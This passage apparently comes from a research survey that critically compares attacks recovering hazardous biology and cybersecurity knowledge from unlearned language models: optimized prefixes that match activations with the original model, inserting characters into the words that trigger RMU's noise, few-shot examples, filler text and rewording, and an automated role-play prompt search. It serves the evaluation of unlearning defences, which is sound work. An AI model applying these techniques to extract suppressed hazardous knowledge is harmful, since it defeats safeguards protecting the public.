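Li and colleagues ran an early test on CUT, the predecessor of RMU. GCG found a working suffix against the base model in fewer than 50 steps, but had found none against the CUT model after 2,500. The gap suggests a large gain in robustness, but the two searches probably faced different obstacles, refusal in the base model and incoherent output in the CUT model.

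Dang and colleagues offer an explanation for RMU. Suppose unlearning has worked perfectly, so that at the chosen layer the activations of every token in a hazardous prompt equal the fixed junk vector $c\,u$ plus a small error $\varepsilon$. The later layers compute the reply from these activations alone. If $F$ stands for everything that happens after that layer, including the calculation of the loss, the slopes at position $i$ are

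$$g_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} F(c\,u + \varepsilon)$$

where $e_i$ is the list of ones and zeros for that position. The experimenter fixed $c$ and $u$ before unlearning, so only $\varepsilon$ depends on the prompt. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the slopes approach zero, and every possible swap seems to make no difference. In support, Dang and colleagues point to Li and colleagues' failed search.

The derivation is plausible but incomplete. Small slopes alone would not stop GCG, because it shortlists swaps by ranking their slopes, whatever their size. The testing stage is probably the bigger problem. If the activations are still scrambled after one swap, all the candidates have about the same loss, and GCG cannot identify which is closer to an escape.

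The position of the suffix also makes the attack harder. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the question, so it cannot change the activations of the question's words, which are already noisy when the model reaches the suffix. A suffix search against RMU is therefore unlikely to succeed even with many more steps.

### Searching for a match with the original model

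Łucki and colleagues moved the optimized text in front of the question, where it can stop RMU from detecting the subject. They also changed the goal of the optimization by building on FLRT, a published attack program that compares the attacked model's activations with those of a second model that already produces the unwanted output. FLRT users have to train this second model themselves, but for unlearning, the original model can be used because it still has the knowledge.

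In general terms, the program gives both models the same prefix, the same question and the same beginning of a reply, and looks for the prefix that minimises the average of

$$\left\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\right\|^2$$

over a set of tokens and layers. As before, $h_\theta(t)$ and $h_0(t)$ are the activations of the unlearned and the original model at token $t$. This is the same distance that RMU's retain term keeps small on harmless text. The attacker now makes it small on hazardous questions, by changing the prompt instead of the weights.

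Because the original model is also given the prefix, the target activations change slightly whenever the prefix changes. Łucki and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing with the original model's activations for the question alone. They dropped FLRT's requirement that the text read naturally, and required a prefix of at least 100 tokens. Against RMU, they compared activations at the three layers that unlearning had altered, and gave early tokens up to twice the weight of late ones because the noise persists once it has begun. They optimized the prefix on only six WMDP questions.

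If every token were fully scrambled, this search would have as little signal to guide it as plain GCG, because the prefix would not change $h_\theta(t)$. Its success suggests that the scrambling is incomplete. RMU may leave the first words of a question unscrambled, and its forget loss applies directly to only one of the three layers it alters. The new loss also reflects partial progress, because the distance falls when a swap delays the noise by a few words, even if the reply is still gibberish.

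The table gives the accuracy of three Zephyr-7B models on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scores 64.4%. Łucki and colleagues trained the third model with direct preference optimization to refuse questions on the same subjects, but it has not unlearned anything.

| Model | Direct questions | With the optimized prefix | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 0.70 |
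| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 0.47 |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 49.0% | 0.58 |

Answer forcing cannot explain these gains, because each prefix was universal and was optimized on so few questions. Although RMU is meant to remove knowledge, the prefixes recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy in the RMU model than in the model trained only to refuse. Fine-tuning recovered still more, but it changes the weights. NPO was the most resistant method in this comparison, but its MMLU score was lower than RMU's (52.1% against 57.1%).

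The order of NPO and refusal training is less certain than it appears in the table. Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. NPO's score then rose from 32.5% to 49.4% and the refusal-trained model's from 30.0% to 47.8%, recovered fractions of 0.55 and 0.53. RMU's score rose from 31.7% to 51.4%, a fraction of 0.62, which was again the highest of the three. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original model scores only 42.6%, the prefixes brought all three models to between 35% and 37%.

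These scores come from letter probabilities, so a high score does not guarantee a usable reply. Some prefixes made the RMU model converse normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest scores did not always restore conversation. The results are strong evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights, but weaker evidence that an attacker could get a helpful explanation from the model.

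### Suffixes found without the unlearned model

This search needs the unlearned model's weights, which an outsider attacking a company's model does not have. The original model is often easier to obtain, and Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, tested whether the original model alone is enough. They used NPO to remove a different topic from each of ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The topics came from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, and one of their examples is a famous novelist and her books.

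Their Dynamic Unlearning Attack is a GCG search for a suffix that works on several questions at once, with the forgotten answer as its target. They varied how much the attacker knows:

- the attacker has the test questions and practises on them;
- the attacker knows the topic and practises on new questions about it, which GPT-4 wrote;
- the attacker knows neither and practises on other topics, using five further unlearned models.

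In each of these settings, they ran the search once on the unlearned model and once on the original. The best suffix raised the score by 15.25 points. The gains were smaller when the attacker knew less, but the suffixes still did better than fixed attack questions written by GPT-4. Searching on the original model worked almost as well as searching on the unlearned one, and slightly better when the practice questions came from GPT-4.

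Yuan and colleagues summarise this as recovering knowledge on 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model's parameters (54% in their introduction). But they plot ROUGE-L recall, which measures word overlap, so 55.2% may be an average overlap and not a share of questions. If so, the models must already have scored about 40% before the attack, because the largest gain was 15.25 points. Most of the "recovered" knowledge would then have been available without an attack.

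The transfer from the original model is the more interesting result. A suffix found on that model cannot exploit a weakness that NPO introduced, which leaves two possible explanations. The suffix may strengthen the model's recall of the topic in general, an effect that would carry over because NPO changes the weights only slightly. Or it may contain pieces of the answer. A suffix optimized on questions about Carmen Montenegro, with the true answers as targets, could easily end up containing the word "historical", which would help any model answer correctly. Optimizing the suffix on other topics is the best protection against this problem, and the models resisted those attacks better.

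Testing the same suffixes on a model that never knew the topic would distinguish between the two explanations. Such a model is hard to get for a famous novelist but easy to get for TOFU's fictitious authors. Suffixes found by searching on the original model may not transfer as well to models unlearned with RMU, because the attacker has to avoid triggering RMU's noise, which the original model doesn't have.

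### Five methods under one search

Diamant and colleagues ran the adapted search on five unlearning methods, more than anyone discussed so far. They tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, in biology and cybersecurity. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with a small retain set. The team trained their own unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, except for ELM, and mostly used versions of Zephyr-7B that the methods' inventors had published.

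They compared the optimized prefix with two attacks that need no access to the model's internals, both of which lead up to the question through a conversation. The Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) uses a fixed script in which the model appears to have already promised to comply with anything. Crescendo approaches the subject over four turns and asks the test question in the fifth. If the model refuses, it switches to an alternative turn, up to twice.

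These are the biology results for the optimized prefix. The original Llama-3-8B scores 69.1% and the original Zephyr-7B 65.9%.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, direct | With prefix | Recovered fraction | Zephyr-7B, direct | With prefix | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.07 | 31.7% | 36.4% | 0.14 |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 0.44 | 26.6% | 49.3% | 0.58 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 0.62 | 25.3% | 51.7% | 0.65 |
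| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 0.79 | 45.6% | 41.4% | −0.21 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 0.84 | 30.7% | 47.4% | 0.47 |

On Llama-3-8B, the five methods' direct scores fall within about eight points of each other, but their scores under attack span 34 points. SimNPO and OrthoGrad have excellent direct scores, but the prefix recovers about four fifths of what they had seemed to remove. Both methods work by lowering the probability of particular answers, and their high recovered fractions suggest that they mostly suppressed the output on this model.

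The SimNPO result on Zephyr-7B shows a flaw in how Diamant and colleagues define the worst case. They take the highest score among the three attacks and ignore the score without an attack, which is higher in this case. An attacker can always ask directly, so the worst-case score should never be lower than the score without an attack.

The conversational attacks, DIA and Crescendo, almost always failed. On Llama-3-8B, neither raised any model's accuracy above 26% in biology. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Diamant and colleagues' conclusion that the models are relatively safe from attackers without full access. Both attacks were designed to overcome refusals, which the scoring ignores, so they could help only by changing the context in some other way. Several models also seem to have answered every question with the same letter under these attacks. Diamant and colleagues give no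 attacked scores for the original models, so we can't tell how much a long scripted conversation lowers accuracy in a model that hasn't unlearned anything.

ELM on Zephyr-7B is the exception. DIA raised its score from 26.6% to 45.8% and Crescendo raised it to 54.1%, higher than the optimized prefix did. A few turns of knowledgeable conversation may be enough to undo ELM's training to write like a novice. Worked examples in the prompt also restore its knowledge. Neither conversational attack worked against ELM on Llama-3-8B, so the weakness does not come from ELM's design alone.

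In cybersecurity, the prefix raised the score of Llama-3-8B unlearned with NPO to 41.7%, close to the original model's 44.4%. OrthoGrad reached 40.0%, SimNPO 38.7% and ELM 32.8%, while RMU stayed at 26.5%. On Zephyr-7B, no method scored above 37% with the prefix.

RMU thus appears to be the most robust method almost everywhere. For Llama-3-8B, damage to the model could be part of the reason: the biology version scores 40.2% on MMLU, compared with 60.1% for the original, and correctly answers 26 of the 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because the SimNPO model has an even lower MMLU score, 37.1%, and still reached 60.1% on the hazardous questions with a prefix. RMU differs from the other methods in its noise, which makes a search fail. Diamant and colleagues compared activations at layers five to seven in every model, a choice that Łucki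 and colleagues had made specifically for RMU, yet their search recovered the least from RMU models.

### Three results for RMU on Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues had already raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU to 53.9%, while Diamant and colleagues got only 36.4% with nominally the same attack. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported a third figure, 27.4%, in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which is mainly about a defence for harmless questions that contain a forgotten term. Compared directly, the three figures would mean that the attack recovers most of the lost accuracy, a little of it, or none, respectively.

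| | Łucki and colleagues | Diamant and colleagues | Dang and colleagues (random perturbations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU model | Published checkpoint | Same published checkpoint | Their own, trained with the usual settings |
| Source of the prefix for the biology score | Six biology questions | Biology questions, number not stated | Cybersecurity forget set |
| Penalty on unnatural text | Dropped | Kept | Not stated |
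| Original model, biology | 64.4% | 65.9% | 64.5% |
| RMU, biology, direct and attacked | 29.9% → 53.9% | 31.7% → 36.4% | 28.0% → 27.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity, direct and attacked | 27.7% → 35.3% | 30.4% → 31.0% | 28.6% → 30.4% |

The 27.4% comes from an attack that Dang and colleagues built from cybersecurity material and then tried on biology questions, so it shows only that this prefix did not carry over to another subject. The 53.9% should instead be compared with their results for attacks built from biology text, which they list separately. In the same cross-subject experiment, the attack did carry over for a variant called Adaptive RMU, which scales the noise to the size of the model's normal activations. Its biology score rose from 29.4% to 41.3%.

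The cybersecurity row is a fairer comparison, because all three groups aimed their attack at the subject they tested. Łucki and colleagues recovered about half of the lost accuracy, while the other two groups recovered 5% and 11%. So the gap between the groups is not limited to the biology questions, and Łucki and colleagues probably just ran a better search.

The difference between 53.9% and 36.4% is a real disagreement, since both groups attacked the same published model. It is also far too large for chance, which moves a score on 1,273 questions by less than three points either way. Several known differences in the set-up could have contributed:

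- **Natural text.** Diamant and colleagues penalised prefixes that read unnaturally or repeated themselves. This rules out many strings that might work, and Łucki and colleagues had removed the requirement as irrelevant.
- **Effort.** Diamant and colleagues state neither the number of search steps nor the number of practice questions. They ran the search in two stages because its result depends on the starting point, so luck plays a part too.
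- **Adjustments for RMU.** They do not mention giving early tokens more weight, or comparing activations over the question itself as well as the reply.
- **Prompt format.** Łucki and colleagues introduce the test as questions about biology, while the examples that Diamant and colleagues print do not name the subject.

The last difference can affect the results. Łucki and colleagues found that some prefixes worked only with the chat template and others only without it. In one case the score was 51.4% in one format and 31.2% in the other, a larger gap than the one between the two studies. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap between the studies is still unknown.

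Similar doubts apply to the prefix search by Dang and colleagues. They ran it for 1,500 steps and describe its goal as making a chosen continuation more likely, without mentioning activations. If they didn't match activations, their attack was closer to plain GCG, which is unlikely to work against RMU.

The higher figure shows that a prefix can raise this model to 53.9%, even if other searches fail to find one. Łucki and colleagues also got past RMU on the same checkpoint without a prefix. They used the model's activations to find the words in each question that triggered the noise, then inserted stray characters into only those words. At one setting, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Inserting characters at regular intervals had hardly any effect, so the attack depended on targeting the right words. It never uses the correct answers,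 so answer forcing is an unlikely explanation.

If 53.9% replaces 36.4% in the results of Diamant and colleagues, RMU drops from the most robust method on Zephyr-7B to the second least robust, just ahead of ELM, which is at 54.1% under Crescendo. The other methods' figures might also rise under a stronger search, so this new ranking isn't reliable either. RMU's 28.1% on Llama-3-8B is also hard to interpret, because it comes from the same search that missed a working prefix on Zephyr-7B.

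Łucki and colleagues warn that methods based on noise can produce misleadingly good results against GCG. A tester who reports a low score under an optimized prompt therefore has to show that the search works. The most direct way is to run the same code on a model that others have already broken. The published RMU checkpoint is a natural choice, and the score to reach is 53.9%. The search used by Diamant and colleagues failed what was in effect this check.

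Publishing the search's loss, the distance between the two models' activations, at the beginning and end would also help and take no extra work. If the distance hardly fell, the search failed and the accuracy is uninformative. If it fell almost to zero and accuracy still stayed at 25%, the later layers had probably lost the knowledge, which would be evidence of unlearning. Readers also need the exact checkpoint, the number of steps and practice questions, the prompt format, the scores of several runs from different starting points, and the original model's score with the same prefix.

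Finally, the tester can try an attack that doesn't search for text. Dang and colleagues tried one on the RMU model that scored 27.4% with their prefix. They used a tampering attack that cancelled the directions unlearning had added to the model's activations, and the model then scored 61.2% on the biology questions. Almost all the knowledge was still in the model, but the prefix search had not recovered it.

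## Few-shot examples and added context

An attacker can also try to recover unlearned knowledge by placing a few solved questions or a passage of text before the question they want answered, which requires no automated search. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A prompt with five examples is called a 5-shot prompt. To recover Carmen Montenegro's genre, an attacker might first show the model correctly answered questions about her birthplace and her parents' jobs, hoping these bring back the rest.

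### Choosing the examples

The main choice in a few-shot attack is how close the examples are to the forgotten subject. Diamant and colleagues took theirs from other WMDP questions, harmless questions on neighbouring topics, and high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. They also tried passages from the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used examples much further from the subject, taking five questions from one of 17 MMLU subjects outside biology, such as jurisprudence or high-school physics.

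If a few-shot example also appears in the test, it reveals the answer to that question, so Jang and colleagues used WMDP questions that didn't overlap with the ones they scored. Different questions can still cover related facts, so running the same examples on the original model helps show how much they reveal. In Diamant and colleagues' biology tests, examples changed the original models' scores by at most 2.3 points, so they revealed little.

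Examples also show the model what an answer looks like. Doshi and Stickland's examples end with the letter of the right option. Diamant and colleagues' examples leave out the options and give the answer in words, although the test question has options and the researchers score the model by letter.

### Reactivating knowledge and teaching it

After such a prompt, a model may answer correctly either because the examples reactivated knowledge still in its weights or because the added text supplied the answer. If the prompt mentions only Montenegro's birthplace and the model then names historical fiction as her genre, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. If the prompt includes a review of her historical novels, the model could have taken the answer from the review. Only reactivation is evidence against an unlearning method, because supplying the answer would also work on a model that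 had never been trained on text about her.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports an early attempt to reactivate unlearned knowledge, using a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Lynch, Guo and colleagues put the opening lines of the first book, or a general summary, before prompts about other parts of the story. The model's completions then showed more familiarity with the books, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model. But the familiarity score rises when completions contain terms specific to Harry Potter, and a summary supplies some of those terms, so part of the gain may be copying.

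Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that teaching defeats unlearning even when the removal was perfect. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their toy example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still knows what cats are, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big striped cat has restored the concept, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, their claim is that with a suitable prompt

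$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the material, and the attack also works on that model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what users send and what the model returns, though they expect these filters to have limits too. Their argument covers only preventing misuse, not privacy.

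The argument is convincing about what unlearning can achieve, but it can't be used to compare methods because it applies equally to all of them. It also depends on how much the attacker has to supply. One sentence is enough for the tiger because the model can infer the rest. But a model can't infer Carmen Montenegro's genre from other facts, so an attacker would have to supply the fact they wanted to extract. The danger is greatest when a short definition or a public document lets the model complete a long chain of reasoning that the attacker couldn't manage alone.

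O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, supply the experiment that *UnUnlearning* lacks. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology material, but they could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool had retrieved it.

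Circuit breaking, the technique behind RR, offered some protection here. It can scramble the processing of hazardous text whether that text comes from the model's memory or from the user. A method that reacts to a topic may therefore work better against knowledge supplied in the prompt than one that removes the knowledge from the model. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

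The filtered models could also serve as the control that WMDP otherwise lacks.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, suspect that optimized prefixes also teach the model information. They calculate that specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, while a 100-token prefix from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. But a prefix that could hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU came from a search on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so it can hardly encode the answers to the rest.

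Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorized the questions, then used seven of those questions to optimize a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix before the questions raised the score of the original model, which had not undergone any unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the gain as knowledge injected by the prefix, though better test-taking could also explain it.

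TOFU has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors. Its score on questions about the other authors also rose, although it had not been trained on anything about them. GPT-4 evidently left patterns in the data that carry over from one author to another. Examples about retained authors might teach a model the same patterns, and testing TOFU's control model would show whether they do.

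### Unrelated examples on RMU and LLMU

Doshi and Stickland used five questions about law or chemistry as few-shot examples. These can't teach a model virology, so any knowledge of it that they recovered was probably still in the weights. They tested RMU and LLMU, an older method that combines gradient ascent with a retain term. They tried about 40 kinds of prompt on each of 12 pairings of an unlearned model with a test, and few-shot examples gave the best score in five. In three of those five, they had used Wikipedia articles to unlearn biology in general and tested the model on MMLU's biology subjects.

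The study counted missing answers as wrong and picked models that scored under 20% on direct questions, which is below chance. Such models often don't answer at all. Dividing a model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it answered gives the share of questions it answered.

| Model and test | Examples | Accuracy | Share answered | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, Llama-3-8B, general biology | College chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57% → 64% |
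| LLMU, Zephyr-7B, general biology | High-school physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 16% → 48% | 47% → 54% |
| RMU, Llama-3-8B, general biology | Jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34% → 42% |
| RMU, Llama-3-8B, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 30% → 30% |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 40% → 37% |

Most of the improvement came from the models answering more often. For LLMU on Llama-3-8B, the extra answers reflected real knowledge. Guessing on 62% of the questions would get about 15% of the whole test right, and this model got 39.6%. For RMU on the WMDP biology questions, the examples got the model to reply with a letter but restored almost no biology knowledge. Its accuracy doubled, but it was right only 30% of the time when it answered, with or without examples.

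### ELM and the methods that stay at chance

Jang and colleagues found that adding five WMDP biology examples to the prompt was ineffective against both RMU and ELM. Diamant and colleagues' results mostly agree, with one large exception. Their biology scores follow.

| Model | Direct | WMDP examples | Neighbouring harmless examples | General biology examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
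| RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
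| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

General biology examples raised the score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM from 26.6% to 55.8%, a recovered fraction of 0.74. Few-shot examples also undid most of ELM's damage to harmless knowledge. On the 100 questions about neighbouring topics, the ELM model scored 28% when asked directly, 77% after WMDP examples and 93% after examples from the same harmless set. The original model scored 98%.

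This result conflicts with Jang and colleagues' less than it first appears. They used WMDP examples, the weakest of the three kinds that Diamant and colleagues tested, which brought ELM to 39.7% in the latter's tests. Jang and colleagues also stopped at five examples, while Diamant and colleagues found that ELM's score generally rose with the number of examples before dipping slightly at the highest numbers. The studies still differ, though, since Diamant and colleagues found a gain of 13 points and Jang and colleagues found no useful gain.

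Few-shot examples may work on ELM because harmless examples make the beginning of the prompt look less hazardous, which keeps ELM's suppression from starting. This is more likely than the explanation that a run of correct answers makes the text look like an expert's and so counteracts ELM's training to write like a novice. If that were the reason, correctly answered WMDP questions should work best, since they show the most expertise. They worked worst on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and general biology worked best. Jang and colleagues also got a similar score out of ELM with meaningless Hindi text, which shows no expertise.

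ELM also leaves the model fluent enough to use a long prompt. But the same method gained only six points on Llama-3-8B, so neither explanation accounts for all the results.

### Why examples can lower the score

Adding examples reduced SimNPO's accuracy on Zephyr-7B from 45.6% to about 27%, although the model could give many of the answers when asked directly. On the harmless questions, SimNPO fell from 67% to 25% and RMU from 47% to 25% or 26%, while the original model stayed at 99%. Here too, each unlearned model probably chose a single letter for every question.

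For RMU, biology examples may trigger the noise before the model reaches the question. That doesn't explain SimNPO, which has no such mechanism. The format of the examples could matter for both methods, because the examples give answers in words but the scoring is by letter. The original models handled this mismatch, but a damaged model may not. Letter and text scores can be far apart in unlearned models. Feng and colleagues report 53.9% by letter under an optimized prefix, and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote.

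Repeating the test with examples that end in letters would separate these causes. Doshi and Stickland's law questions did end in letters, and they made the same published RMU model answer more often.

### Five and ten examples against six methods

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used examples that include the answer letter and found much larger recoveries. Their method, also called RepSelect, finds the strongest directions in the weight changes that unlearning would make and damps them before updating the model. Unlearning tends to share these directions with ordinary text. They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the unwanted answer. They stopped training each model once its predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a small fixed amount. The table gives the models' scores on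 95 WMDP biology questions, with examples from a separate set.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: none | 5 examples | 10 examples | Qwen3.5-9B: none | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 | 0.102 | 0.163 | 0.222 |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.228 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.246 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.215 | 0.097 | 0.222 |
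| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.155 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.223 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Sondej and colleagues describe the score as accuracy in one place and as the probability of the answer per token in another. Accuracy is more likely, because the original Llama model scores only 0.160 where they clearly report answer probability. If the score is accuracy, guessing a letter at random would give 0.25.

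On Llama-3.1-8B, five examples brought NPO and UNDIAL almost exactly to the original model's level, which guessing can't explain. GradDiff reached 0.394, but it had scored 0.320 before the attack, so the examples added only 0.074. RMU ended slightly above the chance level of 0.25 and SimNPO stayed below it, so their scores are little or no evidence of recovered knowledge.

The Qwen scores are a poor measure of the models' knowledge. Even the original model's score starts at 0.102, far below guessing, and rises as the examples show it how to answer. No model in the Qwen half of the table reaches 0.25.

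NPO's complete recovery contradicts the 24.7% that Diamant and colleagues found for it on Llama-3-8B with WMDP examples. The two tests differ in the base model, the form of the examples and the strength of the unlearning. Diamant and colleagues' unlearned model had lost 11 points on MMLU and most of its accuracy on neighbouring topics, while Sondej and colleagues allowed hardly any damage. A badly damaged model may be unable to follow examples that a lightly unlearned one still can, which would explain part of NPO's apparent robustness in the earlier test.

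Sondej and colleagues ran the same attack on a tendency, encouraging cruelty to animals, and measured the probability of harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with RMU, five examples raised that probability from 0.004 to 0.178, close to the original model's 0.200 with the same examples. With UNDIAL it reached 0.199, but it was already 0.156 without examples, the same as in the original model, so the examples had no unlearning to reverse.

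RepSelect's scores near zero are the best in the table, but they are strangely low. A model with no knowledge of biology that had learned the format from ten examples should score about 0.25 by guessing. RepSelect's models either avoid the right letter or don't reply with a letter at all, even though their MMLU scores are within one or two points of the originals'. Few-shot prompting clearly failed against them, but that doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Scoring the models by letter probabilities would be an easy first check.

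## Rewording, role-play and automated prompt search

A few-shot attack leaves the question about the forgotten fact unchanged. An attacker can instead reword the question, put irrelevant text in front of it, set it in a story, or ask for something that follows from the fact. The attacker can do all of this through an ordinary chat window and can have a second language model write the prompts.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) gives a reason to expect such attacks to succeed. Unlearning methods usually train on facts in a single form, and the model can often still produce the same facts when prompted in another form, such as a fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice question.

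### Fixed rewordings and filler text

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3 families. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, to rewrite the WMDP biology questions in four ways: as a conversation between two people, as a poem, without technical terms, and with up to three technical terms replaced by letters such as X and Y. They also tested the unchanged questions with meaningless English, Latin or Hindi filler in front of them.

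The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by the most probable letter. Three of the methods are new here. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) is based on projections, RepNoise adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text, and RMU+LAT combines RMU with a form of adversarial training. The last column shows results on a 100-question sample of the general exam MMLU.

| Method | Plain question | Best of four rewordings | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | General exam |
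|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 35.2% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.3% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 26.6% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 53.3% |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0% | 31.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 27.9% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 28.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 45.6% |
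| RepNoise | 25.3% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 37.2% |

Only ELM gained more than four points from any of these prompts. For TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT, Jang and colleagues suspect that general damage to the models explains part of the apparent robustness. The exam sample is too small to show how much, since a score on 100 questions can vary by about ten points either way by chance.

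Hindi filler raised the scores of all five ELM models in the study by 18 to 27 points. The Zephyr-7B version reached 57.3%, against 66.5% for the original model, a recovered fraction of about 0.74. The Llama-3-8B version rose from 34.5% to 59.2%. On ELM's Llama-3-8B version, Diamant and colleagues had gained almost nothing with scripted conversations and only six points with worked examples. Both groups probably attacked the same published weights, so those earlier attacks now seem to have been weak, and ELM seems vulnerable in general.

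The Hindi passage's effect may come from its length rather than its language. It is longer than the other two passages, and models of this kind split Hindi script into many more tokens than English, so it pushes the question much further from the start of the prompt. English filler also raised ELM's score on Zephyr-7B, from 30.2% to 39.8% in one run and 35.2% in another. Testing an English passage with as many tokens as the Hindi one would show whether length or language is responsible.

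The rewordings also did little to hide the hazardous subject matter that RMU reacts to. The version with letters defines each letter before asking the question, so the technical terms come first. In the other versions, Claude rewrote only the question, and the answer options presumably kept their technical terms. Łucki and colleagues, however, got past RMU on Zephyr-7B by breaking up the words that set off the noise. So RMU withstands casual rewording, but the model may still have the knowledge. A reworded question can also lose necessary details, and Jang and colleagues list no scores for the original models on the reworded questions.

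They also applied linear probes to the Zephyr-7B models. These small classifiers learn to predict the right option from the activations at one layer, so they can detect an answer that the model doesn't write. The probes found no meaningful information after RMU. With ELM, the Hindi filler raised the probes' accuracy along with the model's own. The filler therefore let the answer reach activations from which ELM normally keeps it, and didn't just change the format of the reply.

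This result also limits what the RMU probes can show, because a probe uses only the activations that a particular prompt produces. The ELM model's weights were the same with and without the filler, yet the probes recovered the answers far better with it. The probes evidently missed knowledge in the RMU model too, since the optimized prefix that Łucki and colleagues found raised the same published model's score to 53.9%.

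### A search for the best wording

Jang and colleagues used the same few kinds of rewording on every question. Rybak and colleagues search for a separate wording for each question with their program REBEL. It uses a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as the attacker that writes the prompts and as the judge that scores the replies. For a TOFU question, the search runs as follows:

1. The program asks the plain question and stops if the judge finds a leak.
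2. Otherwise, the attacker writes 1,500 variants, using devices such as role-play, fiction and hypothetical scenarios.
3. The unlearned model replies to each variant, and the judge gives each reply a leakage score from 0 to 1. The search ends as soon as one reply counts as a leak.
4. If none does, the program keeps the 20 best prompts and the attacker writes 80 variants of each.
5. Three more rounds follow, with 50 variants of the best 12 prompts, 40 of the best 8 and 40 of the best 5.

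A question that never leaks therefore costs

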